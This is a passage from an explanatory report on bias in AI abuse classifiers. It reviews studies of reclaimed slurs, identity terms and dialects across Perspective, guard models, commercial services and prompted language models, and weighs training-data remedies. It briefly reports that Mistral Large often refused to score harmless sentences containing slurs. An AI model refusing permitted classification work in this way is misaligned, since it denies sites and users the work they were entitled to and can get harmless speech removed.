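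Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two for each text, judged 15.5% of the texts to be harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% to be harmful if the author did not.

Part of this gap follows from the definition of harm that the annotators received. It listed nine things that are harmful when an outsider does them, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, and two that are harmful when anyone does them, which were putting someone in reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system. But in-group texts were more likely to count as harmful when the author applied the slur to other people. Some uses by outsiders were more acceptable, such as quoting a slur or objecting to it.

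Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models that were current in 2023. The language models received the same definition of harm as the annotators. One version of the test gave them only the text, a second added whether the author was in the group, and a third added both this and four worked examples with explanations. The rates below are estimates for in-group authors, derived from the published precision and recall and the 15.5% share of harmful texts.

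| Model | Harmless texts flagged: text only | Harmless texts flagged: author and examples | Harmful texts missed: text only | Harmful texts missed: author and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 3% | 10% |
| LLaMA 2 | 70% | 21% | 10% | 22% |
| Mistral | 38% | 11% | 35% | 72% |

Stating the author's identity without examples led GPT-3.5 and Mistral to flag fewer harmless texts, but LLaMA 2 still flagged about 77% of them. With the examples, all three models flagged far fewer. Much of Mistral's drop came from flagging less text of any kind, since it then also missed most of the harmful texts. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 did get more accurate, though they still flagged between a fifth and two fifths of the harmless texts.

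The paper's most quoted result, that models did worst on texts with clear signs of an in-group author, such as "some of us", is misleading. No F1 score on these 464 texts exceeded 0.24, but the published recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, so only about 15 of the texts can have been harmful. With so few harmful texts, even a modest number of wrongful flags makes F1 very low. The false positive rates on these texts were about 59% for GPT-3.5, 45% for LLaMA 2 and 28% for Mistral, lower than for in-group texts as a whole.

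F1 is also a poor measure for comparing in-group authors with outsiders. A program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.27 for in-group authors and 0.90 for outsiders, where the best model's F1 is 0.82.

Comparing texts that differ only in the slur gives clearer evidence that the models react to the word. The choice of slur accounted for at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when it saw only the text. The models' share fell as they received more context.

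Newer systems have not solved the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, four moderation models and Perspective on the 300 posts Chance and colleagues had collected, which contain reclaimed or hostile slurs. None reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Worked examples, which helped in the earlier test, may help more than definitions.

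Some of this failure comes from the labels. Annotators assumed the author belonged to the group when they judged whether a use was reclaimed, but the basic prompt gave the models only a description of the task. The Black annotators also agreed so little with one another that no model could have matched them all.

### Should a claimed identity count?

The error rate of a classifier that sees only the text depends on who uses the site. In the gender-queer texts, the average chance that a post is harmful is 15.5% if no authors are outsiders, 22% if one in ten is, 49% if half are, and 82.4% if all are. As with the word "gay", a score that is right for a general forum can therefore be wrong in a group for trans people.

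A classifier that has no information about a post's author has to rely on a default assumption about who wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their annotators' decisions on whether to report a post. The scores were closer to the decisions annotators made when they imagined an outsider as the author for the n-word and an anti-gay slur, but not for "b*tch".

Whether a message is abusive can also depend on who is talking to whom, which the words alone may not show. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old receiving the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is harmless if an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present, but a warning sign of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult.

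To avoid these mistakes, a classifier could use the pronouns or flag in a profile to infer who is speaking, but anyone can add these in a few seconds. If a rainbow flag protected a user from removal, people who wanted to post anti-gay slurs would soon display one. The formula above also applies here if false claims of membership replace outsiders. If half the authors who claim membership are lying, about half of their posts with slurs are harmful, so the claim is very weak evidence that a post is harmless.

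Checking users' claims about their identity could do more harm than ignoring them, because a platform would have to collect proof of sexuality, gender identity or race. Dorn and colleagues note that publicly classifying people as trans can endanger those who conceal it for safety. Sabadin and colleagues point out that systems that read more of a conversation also expose more ordinary private speech to analysis.

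The objection rules out treating a claimed identity as a complete defence, but it is weaker against using the claim as one clue among several. Moderators can also consider whom the slur refers to, whether the writer is quoting it, and how the recipient replies. These are all harder to fake than a profile, and moderators can assess them without establishing anyone's identity. A false claim also does little for a harasser if the people he addresses can still report him and a person reviews the report.

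## Do classifiers built on large language models make the same errors?

Moderation systems built on large language models make many of the same errors as older classifiers, but they classify plain statements about a group much more accurately. They still often misclassify slurs, quoted hate and dialect, and different systems give different results for identical sentences. Most published figures are for models from 2023 to 2025.

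### Three kinds of system

A site can screen text with a commercial moderation service, a guard model or a general language model. A commercial service works much like Perspective, scoring texts for categories the company has defined. Guard models are often open, so a site can run one on its own computers. They return a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a category of harm. A general model, such as GPT-4o or Claude, needs a prompt that states the site's policy and asks whether a text breaks it. These kinds overlap; for example, OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4o share a base model, according to Chance and Chang.

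Any of these systems can pick up misleading cues from the unlabelled text its underlying model first learns from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found African American English (AAE) in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major text collections, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters had removed it. Mistakes by older classifiers can therefore leave newer models with few ordinary examples of the dialect.

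Models also learn associations with the dialect. Haq and Saldías summarise a 2024 study by Hofmann and others, in which language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect suggested their race. The contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes a newer study that gave ten open models 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

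Haq and Saldías tested two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, with 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but hardly ever refused when the request was in AAE. The researchers used only one AAE request, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so its casual tone could also explain the result.

These three studies show that a model can respond differently to a dialect than to the name of the group that speaks it, but none of them measures abuse detection.

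Guard models also learn cues from their training texts, which are labelled safe or unsafe and include many requests to a chatbot. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the multilingual training data for two recent guard models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, are mostly machine-translated English safety data. A wrong label in the English data can therefore carry over into many languages. A guard model may also do badly on texts unlike those it was trained on. When Chance and Chang tested WildGuard, a 2024 model for conversations with chatbots, on social media posts, it flagged every post with a reclaimed slur and nearly every post with a hostile slur.

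The wording of the policy can also affect these errors. The hate speech policy of ShieldGemma, a 2024 guard model from Google, bans racial slurs but permits positive statements about protected groups, so it is unclear whether friendly uses of a slur are allowed. Chance and Chang added a sentence stating that reclaimed language does not break the rules. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones. The sentence helped somewhat, since the drop was larger for reclaimed uses, but it also made the model more lenient towards real abuse.

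### Commercial services in 2024

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. Not all of these services use large language models; Amazon, for example, says its models are based on BERT. The researchers used four datasets with human labels. ToxiGen contains statements about groups, many of them written by a language model and free of slurs. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes, Civil Comments contains the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues used, and HateXplain consists of short posts. The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each service flagged.

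| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 44.2 |
| Google text moderation | 39.1 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4 | 32.0 | 20.4 | 61.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 5.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 | 41.1 |
| Perspective | 1.2 | 21.8 | 3.3 | 42.3 |

The false positive rate depends on the dataset as much as on the service. OpenAI's rate was seven times as high on HateXplain as on ToxiGen. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen statements but missed 75% of the hateful ones.

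Hartmann and colleagues replaced words for minorities with words for dominant groups in about 26,000 template sentences and 9,000 posts from HateXplain to isolate the effect of identity terms. Words for LGBTQ people raised scores in every service. "Gay" added 0.24 on average, while the broader LGBTQ label added 0.05. Amazon's service also gave higher scores to harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's had the smallest differences overall. Words for Latino people usually scored lower than words for white people.

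On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. It also flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, which is puzzling because words such as "Muslim" had no large effect in the swap test.

One possible explanation is that Google's score rises when a sentence mentions any religion. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would then make little difference, even if both words raised the score a great deal. A result in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) supports this. The study compared the typical score of harmless template sentences about each group with the typical score of all harmless ones. In Google's service, the ratio was 2.16 for both Christians and other religions.

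Their figure may not reflect errors by the classifier, however, because Proebsting and colleagues used the highest score for each text, and Google's service scores topics, such as "religion and belief", "health" and "politics", as well as kinds of harm. A sentence about Muslims should score high for religion. A site would be wrong to treat that score as a sign of abuse, but it might do so if it applied one threshold to every category.

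### Text about groups in comments and stories

Proebsting and colleagues tested five systems: the Google, OpenAI and Perspective services, the guard model Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt from its maker, Anthropic. The systems classified about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and 24,000 longer ones, mostly plots of films and television episodes. The study's main measure divides the false positive rate for texts about a group by the rate for all texts, so a value above 1 means the system wrongly flags texts about that group more often than texts overall.

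OpenAI's service flagged about 20% of all harmless short texts. Its rate for harmless texts about religions other than Christianity was 2.19 times as high, which implies about 44%. Llama Guard's rate was highest for harmless texts about white people, at 2.33 times its overall rate. The figures for Claude are unreliable because they imply that it flagged 118% of the harmless texts about white people (1.97 times its overall rate of 60%).

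The ratios don't show that the identity terms caused the errors, since texts about religion or race may also be more heated. The researchers read 50 short texts that OpenAI's service had flagged but that were labelled harmless in the datasets. Of these, 42 were about politics and 23 contained biased speech against a named group, so nearly half of the apparent errors may have been reasonable flags for a hate speech filter.

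The template sentences avoid this problem. OpenAI's service did not wrongly flag any sentences about men, women, racial groups, Christians or disabled people. Its false positive rate for sentences about LGBTQ people was 3.59 times the overall rate, though this ratio doesn't show how many sentences the service flagged. OpenAI had used similar template sentences in training, so the lack of errors for the other groups is only weak evidence that the service treats them fairly in real comments.

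Systems with several categories can also put harmless text in the wrong category, an error that a single toxicity score cannot make. The systems that reported categories tended to flag harmless text about disability as self-harm, and text about sexual orientation, whether gay or straight, as sexual content.

The story plots are less useful for studying abuse. Proebsting and colleagues counted a plot as harmless if its age rating made it suitable for teenagers, but most of the wrongly flagged plots they read contained violence. OpenAI's false positive rate for stories about men was five times its overall rate, possibly because those stories contain more shootings, which a service that scores violence should detect.

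### When systems disagree about the same sentence

Whether a post stays up can depend on which moderation system a site uses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four prompted general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They combined the names of 125 groups with hateful phrases and calls to action to make 958,500 sentences, and added 378,750 positive and neutral ones.

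Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.94 on average in Mistral's service and 0.42 in OpenAI's. This gap exaggerates the disagreement because the services use different scales. Mistral's flags texts that score above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40, so the two services classify many sentences the same way despite giving them quite different scores.

The systems' scores differed least for sexual orientation, race and gender, and most for education, class and interest groups, such as animal rights activists. Some of this variation comes from different definitions of hate speech. A system designed to detect attacks on protected characteristics should score an insult to activists lower than the same insult to Muslims, but a system designed to detect hostility in general should not.

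The positive sentences are a better test of wrongful flags. In five of the seven systems, positive sentences without slurs had an average score below 0.02. In the other two, Perspective and Mistral's service, the average was about 0.1. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave such praise 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high scores as false positives, but the scores may be correct, since many readers would call praise for the Klan hateful.

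The systems differed more on sentences with slurs. For positive sentences with slurs for Black people, such as "All [slur] are great people", Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs. A site that treats a refusal as a flag would remove harmless uses of slurs along with hostile ones.

### Guard models in eleven languages

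In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested whether systems can tell hate from harmless text that resembles it. They used sentences from HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. All the hateful sentences expressed hate implicitly, without slurs, swearing or open insults, so a system could not recognise them by their vocabulary.

Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, and the third advises the company. Tuteliq sells systems designed to detect harmful behaviour instead of harmful words, which is the approach the paper recommends. The researchers disclose this interest, and they tested none of the company's products.

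They compared a list of offensive words, an open toxicity classifier and three guard models from 2025. Their main measure was the AUC, which they compared with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that a person labels correctly. The two measures are roughly comparable because the AUC of a system that gives only yes-or-no answers equals its balanced accuracy.

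Across five systems and eleven languages, 51 of the 55 combinations scored reliably below the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. All four exceptions involved guard models, and three were in French, where the native speakers often disagreed with the test's labels. The guard models fell short in 29 of their 33 combinations.

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | English: AUC | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Arabic: AUC |
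|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 43.9% | 51.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 | 43.4% | 49.7% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |

Native speakers scored 0.99 in English and 0.86 in Arabic. The English score is inflated because HateCheck excludes sentences on which its annotators disagreed.

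Larger models did much better in most of the eleven languages. Averaged over the nine languages other than Arabic and romanised Hindi, the AUC was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both larger models. The AUC hardly improved in Arabic and romanised Hindi, even though PolyGuard's developers had trained PolyGuard in both languages.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the output of all five systems depends largely on the form of a text, not on what it does. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. A model may fail in Arabic because its Arabic is poor. Guard models also apply broad safety policies and are normally used to screen requests to chatbots, so some of their "errors" may follow from a different definition of harm. The test leaves out open hate, which these models would probably catch more often.

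The paper also identifies Arabic as the language in which PolyGuard most often wrongly flags text and most often misses hate. The evidence is strong for the missed hate but weak for the wrongful flags. PolyGuard's rates of wrongful flags ranged from 57% to 69% across the eleven languages, and the researchers calculated that a spread this large would be expected by chance even if the model treated every language equally. For example, if ten languages each had 100 test sentences and a true error rate of 10%, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

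A small decision by a site, such as which labels count as a flag, can matter more than the choice of model. Qwen3Guard labels a text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". When the researchers counted only "unsafe" as a flag, the small version flagged 40% to 50% of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages. When they also counted "controversial", it flagged 78% to 85%.

### Dialect

The clearest evidence on dialect comes from the early 2026 test of 19 prompted models, 18 of which labeled messages toxic more often in AAE than in standard English. Other tests have had mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

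In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) asked three small open models, Phi-3 Mini, Aya 23 and Mistral NeMo, to rate the toxicity of ToxiGen statements in 60 varieties of ten languages or language families. They produced most of the varieties by machine translation or with programs that convert standard text into dialect. They then calculated two kinds of consistency from each model's accuracy, the share of its ratings that matched human ones:

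Dialectal consistency = 1 − average |accuracy in the standard variety − accuracy in a dialect|

Multilingual consistency = 1 − variance of accuracy across the standard languages

Faisal and colleagues conclude that the models handle dialects slightly worse than languages, because dialectal consistency averaged 96.2% and multilingual consistency 99.4%. In comparable units, however, all three models varied more between languages than between dialects. The multilingual score is based on variance, which squares differences and so makes small ones look smaller, while the dialectal score is based on the average difference. Mistral NeMo's multilingual score of 98.75% implies a variance of 0.0125, or a typical difference of about 11 percentage points between languages. Its dialectal score of 91.75% implies an average difference of about 8 points between dialects.

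For English dialects, the average difference in accuracy was 2 to 4 points. This is weak evidence of fair treatment, because the models' ratings matched human ones only about half the time. Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of errors. If a model rated 10% of texts too high in one dialect and 10% too low in another, and rated the rest correctly, it would be equally accurate in both.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. It measured error rates separately for harmless and harmful requests and found problems with both. It used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful requests in five varieties of English. An open filter from 2022, built on the small language model DistilBERT, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Indian English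 was close to that for standard English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower.

OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged only about five of the 2,400 harmless requests in standard English. It missed more of the harmful requests when they were in dialect, catching 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. The harmful requests were for images, such as violent or sexual ones, so these figures may not hold for abusive messages.

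Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filters were reacting to unusual spelling in general. They added random typos to the standard requests until a separate language model rated them just as different from the originals as the dialect versions. In the most extreme case, the dialect changed the flag rate by 28 percentage points more than the typos did. The filters were therefore reacting to something more specific than unusual spelling. It may not always have been the dialect, because the rewriting also changed the wording. In one request for a picture of a bedroom, GPT-5.4 described the unmade bed as "all messed up", which might raise a score in any variety of English.

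### What has improved

Classifiers built on large language models have improved most clearly on plain statements about a group. Five of the seven systems that Fasching and Lelkes tested gave positive sentences low scores, whereas early Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high score. In Wang and Song's September 2026 test of four Chinese models, differences in wrongful flags also largely disappeared when only the group's name changed. "Gay" remains an exception in some services.

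The better guard models also use context more, at least in English. Compared with the toxicity classifier, the larger Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged half as many of the difficult harmless sentences and missed about a fifth as much of the hate. A different threshold could not explain both improvements, since it would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. PolyGuard had a high AUC but still flagged 61% of the harmless English sentences at its default threshold.

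Classifiers have probably become better at handling negation too, though there is little direct evidence. In December 2020, Perspective wrongly flagged nearly all the sentences in HateCheck that negate a hateful statement. Hartmann and colleagues later read 928 harmless texts that the five commercial services had flagged in 2024. They attributed 5% of Perspective's errors and 2% of Microsoft's to negation, and none of Amazon's, Google's or OpenAI's. But these are shares of each service's errors, so they would be low even for a service that handled negation badly if the datasets contained few negated sentences.

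Classifiers still wrongly flag criticism that quotes or refers to hate, so a person who repeats an insult to object to it risks having the objection removed. The small Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of such sentences in HateCheck, only slightly fewer than the two BERT models in the original test. Counter-speech also made up 6% to 9% of the wrongful flags that Hartmann and colleagues read.

There is little evidence yet on whether systems released in 2026 have fixed the remaining problems. *AfriGuard* (2026) tests some of that year's open models, along with older guard models, in ten African languages. But its labels cover safety in general, so a wrong "unsafe" verdict may not involve an identity term or a dialect. A site can check a new model for both kinds of error by testing it, with the prompt and threshold the site plans to use, on sentences that differ only in the group they mention or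 the dialect they are written in.

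## Does changing the training data remove the bias?

Changing the training data can reduce the bias considerably but has not removed it, and one popular kind of edit usually makes it worse. The right change depends on whether the bias comes from a skewed sample, which extra harmless examples can balance, or from raters' mistakes, which only relabeling can correct.

### Adding harmless examples

"Gay" became a cue for toxicity in the Wikipedia data because too few harmless comments contained it. Dixon and colleagues therefore added harmless texts containing "gay" and other affected words until the share of toxic texts among those containing each word matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths because shortness was also a cue for toxicity.

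Harmless comments with these words were rare, so the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. Raters checked 1,000 of the passages and agreed that 99.5% were harmless. The passages added less than 4% to the training data. Most of them probably contained "gay", because the data already had an estimated 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments with that word, and it would take about 3,200 more harmless texts to bring the toxic share down to 9.6%.

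A control model received 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles.

| Measure | Original data | Balanced passages added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |

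The unit of the equality differences is uncertain, so only their relative changes can be interpreted with much confidence. The false positive equality difference fell by 29% with the balanced passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. The improvement therefore came from training the model on harmless text that contained identity terms, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely fell.

After encyclopaedia text was added to the training data, about 70% of the difference between terms remained, possibly because encyclopaedia prose is a poor substitute for comments. A model may learn that "gay" is harmless in a paragraph about legislation and still classify "I am gay" as abuse. The method also helps only with listed terms, and Jigsaw's later versions of Perspective did not improve for groups without added examples.

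### Swapping terms

Park and colleagues balanced their sexism data by copying the training tweets, swapping the male and female words in the copies, and keeping the labels. "Woman" and "man" then occur equally often in sexist tweets, so neither word predicts the label.

They combined swapping with two other remedies. The first was to use word vectors from which another team had removed gender stereotypes. The second was to train the model on the larger Twitter dataset, which had shown little gender bias, before training it on the sexist tweets. The table shows the results for a network that reads a tweet word by word. Each gap is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between sentences with male words and sentences with female words.

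| Remedy | Gap in wrongful flags | Gap in missed abuse | AUC, balanced test sentences | AUC, original tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30.1 | 0.633 | 0.887 |
| Debiased vectors | 27.0 | 27.4 | 0.658 | 0.882 |
| Swapping | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.657 | 0.879 |
| Swapping and debiased vectors | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| All three | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Swapping did nearly all the work, and the debiased vectors did not help by themselves. Together they cut the gap in wrongful flags by 89%. But the AUC on the balanced sentences rose only from 0.633 to 0.667, so a harmless sentence still outscored an abusive one a third of the time. The classifier had become almost equally bad for both sexes. (Flagging sentences by coin toss would also close the gap.)

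Only the larger dataset made the classifier much better at recognising abuse. With all three remedies, its AUC on the balanced sentences was 0.854. A similar network with self-attention reached 0.912, with a gap in wrongful flags of 3 points. Either is a better choice for most sites than the model with the smallest gap in the table. The AUC on the original tweets fell by about 3 points, but some of that loss may be harmless, because those tweets have the same skew as the training data and a model that uses the skew scores higher on them. Swapping was less effective in a network with max-pooling, where a gap of about 10 points remained.

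This method suits gender because most gendered words come in pairs. For other groups, swapping the identity term can change whether a comment is abusive, as when "black power" becomes "white power", which makes the copied label wrong.

Editors can also change a text so that its label reverses, as Gardner and colleagues recommended. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested how training on such edits affects the way models classify harmless texts that mention a group. They trained some BERT models on original texts alone and others on a mixture of original and edited texts. They then tested the models on tweets containing gendered or identity words and on sentences from HateCheck.

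| Model and test texts | Harmless flagged: original data | Harmless flagged: with edits | Abuse missed: original data | Abuse missed: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck (women) | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In three of the four tests, the edits led to more wrongful flags and fewer misses. This may be partly because the models flagged more text, which a higher threshold could correct. For sexist tweets, the average of the two error rates fell from 40% to 35%, so the model improved overall. But at the threshold used, it flagged more than twice as many harmless tweets with gendered words as it had before the edits.

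Sen and colleagues trace the problem to edits that reverse the label by changing the group word. If an editor turns "Women can't drive" into "Beginners can't drive", a model trained on both sentences learns to treat "women" as a sign of sexism, because the sentences are nearly identical but have opposite labels. The sexism data contained only edits from sexist to harmless, which would strengthen this association.

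The hate speech edits were more varied, and 55% of them changed words that express emotion. This may explain the exception in the table, because the model trained on them correctly left sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" unflagged. Mixing edits to group words with other edits, such as added negations, also produced fewer wrongful flags in hate speech detection than edits to group words alone, without lowering F1.

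### Filtering examples and discounting known cues

A developer can also remove texts that reinforce the bias instead of adding new ones. Zhou and colleagues tried this with a RoBERTa classifier on about 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset, 32,000 of them labelled toxic. They used two filtering methods, each of which kept a third of the training data.

The first method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and discards the tweets that most of them label correctly, because a simple classifier probably succeeds by using a superficial cue. The second, DataMaps, tracks a model's confidence in each tweet's correct label during training. Tweets are "easy" if confidence stays high, "hard" if it stays low, and "ambiguous" if it fluctuates.

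The team also tested an ensemble, which changes the training rather than the data. It pairs the main model with a simple one that sees only the suspected cues, such as the number of swear words. During training, the two make a joint prediction:

joint probability of a label ∝ *p* × *b*^*g*

Here *p* is the main model's probability for the label, *b* is the simple model's, and *g* is a learned weight for how much the joint prediction relies on the simple model. If swear words alone give the right label, the joint prediction is nearly correct, so training adjusts the main model only slightly. The main model is therefore less likely to learn to use swear words as a cue. After training, the developer discards the simple model.

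The table shows the share of harmless test tweets that each model flagged. The headings give the number of harmless tweets, calculated from the published rates and F1 scores.

| Training | Accuracy | Neutral identity terms (293 tweets) | Possibly offensive identity words (14 tweets) | Swear words (205 tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 94.2% | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% |
| Ensemble, swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 85.7% | 43.7% |
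| Ensemble, all listed words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 83.3% | 67.2% |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 85.7% | 68.0% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3% | 7.4% | 85.7% | 64.4% |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.5% | 6.3% | 85.7% | 62.0% |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.0% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 60.3% |

The possibly offensive identity words include slurs and reclaimed slurs. Of the 553 test tweets containing such a word, raters labelled all but 14 as toxic, so the 85.7% rate represents 12 of 14 tweets. The best result in that column, 71.4%, is only two tweets fewer. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether these methods help with reclaimed slurs.

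The ensemble helped most with harmless swearing, but it made many more errors overall. Discounting swear words reduced the wrongful flags on these tweets from about 133 to 90, while total errors on the 12,893 test tweets rose by almost 600. Most of the new errors were tweets with swear words that raters had labelled toxic and the model now passed. According to the published F1 scores, these misses rose from about 30 to nearly 600. Restoring the simple model for the test brought accuracy back to 94.2%. Much of the original accuracy had therefore come from reacting to swear words.

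Some of these errors may be the raters' mistakes rather than the models'. For example, the raters had labelled the tweet "I wish I wasn't so annoying like I even piss myself off" toxic, so a model that correctly passes it is marked wrong. To test the models on abuse without swearing, the team used 3,000 handwritten sentences, 300 of them toxic, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell." All the models performed poorly. The ensembles did better than the ordinary model, but the models trained on filtered data did not.

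Filtering the training data to keep the hard tweets did not reduce accuracy, and it cut wrongful flags on neutral identity terms from about 30 to 18. It did little to reduce wrongful flags on swearing. Keeping the easy tweets instead worked about as well on both measures, even though toxicity and the listed words correlate more strongly in them than in the full data. Weakening a correlation in the data is evidently not a reliable way to make a model rely on it less.

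Filtering also needs enough harmless examples to choose from. In the Hatebase dataset, 83% of all tweets counted as toxic, as did 99.7% of the easy ones. Among the hard tweets, African American English (AAE) was associated with toxicity slightly more strongly than in the full dataset.

### Correcting labels

Filtering and ensembles don't change any labels, which is a serious limitation if raters misread a dialect. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared them with relabelling. They used GPT-3, guided by only four example pairs, to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 tweets.

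| Training | F1 | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Ensemble, dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 92.5 | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 1.80 |
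| DataMaps, hard | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| DataMaps, easy | 91.9 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 1.94 |
| Relabelled data | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Relabelling gave the best results on both kinds of comparison. Training on the hard tweets gave the second-best result on harmless AAE tweets, but it widened the ratio between Black and white authors' flag rates because the rate for white authors fell by a larger proportion. The ensemble that discounted dialect had little effect.

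The likely reason is that the other methods still train a model to reproduce the raters' decisions. If raters called a friendly AAE greeting toxic, a model that discounts the dialect will learn to predict that label from some other feature. Relabelling corrects the label before the model learns from it. The F1 score fell by less than a point, and even that loss is uncertain, since the test labels still contained the original errors.

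The evidence for relabelling is weaker than the ranking suggests. The false positive rates come from only about 394 harmless AAE tweets. The ordinary model flagged 66 of them, the model trained on hard tweets flagged 54, and the model trained on relabelled data flagged 50. In the comparison by author, training on a random third of the data lowered the ratio to 1.60, which is most of the reduction achieved by relabelling, which lowered it to 1.53.

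The experiment also lacked a control like the one Dixon and colleagues used. Changing 954 randomly chosen AAE labels from toxic to harmless would probably also have made the model more lenient towards AAE, without targeting labels that were wrong. The best evidence that the method found real mistakes is the researchers' own check of 50 relabelled tweets, where they agreed with most of the changes.

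Zhou and colleagues warn against using their translations in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. They recommend using translations written by people and labels from AAE speakers or experts. Newer models still have trouble with AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they tended to continue AAE text in standard American English. Grammar triggered this most strongly, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

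A developer could skip the translation and have a current model label the text, but that may bring the bias back. Nearly all the models in the early 2026 annotation test rated AAE messages more harshly than the same messages in standard English. Model labels have a related problem with identity terms. The four models that Wang and Song tested are suited to large-scale labelling, but two of them miss more hatred of women than the others do, and a classifier trained on their labels would probably miss it too.

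### Generating new examples

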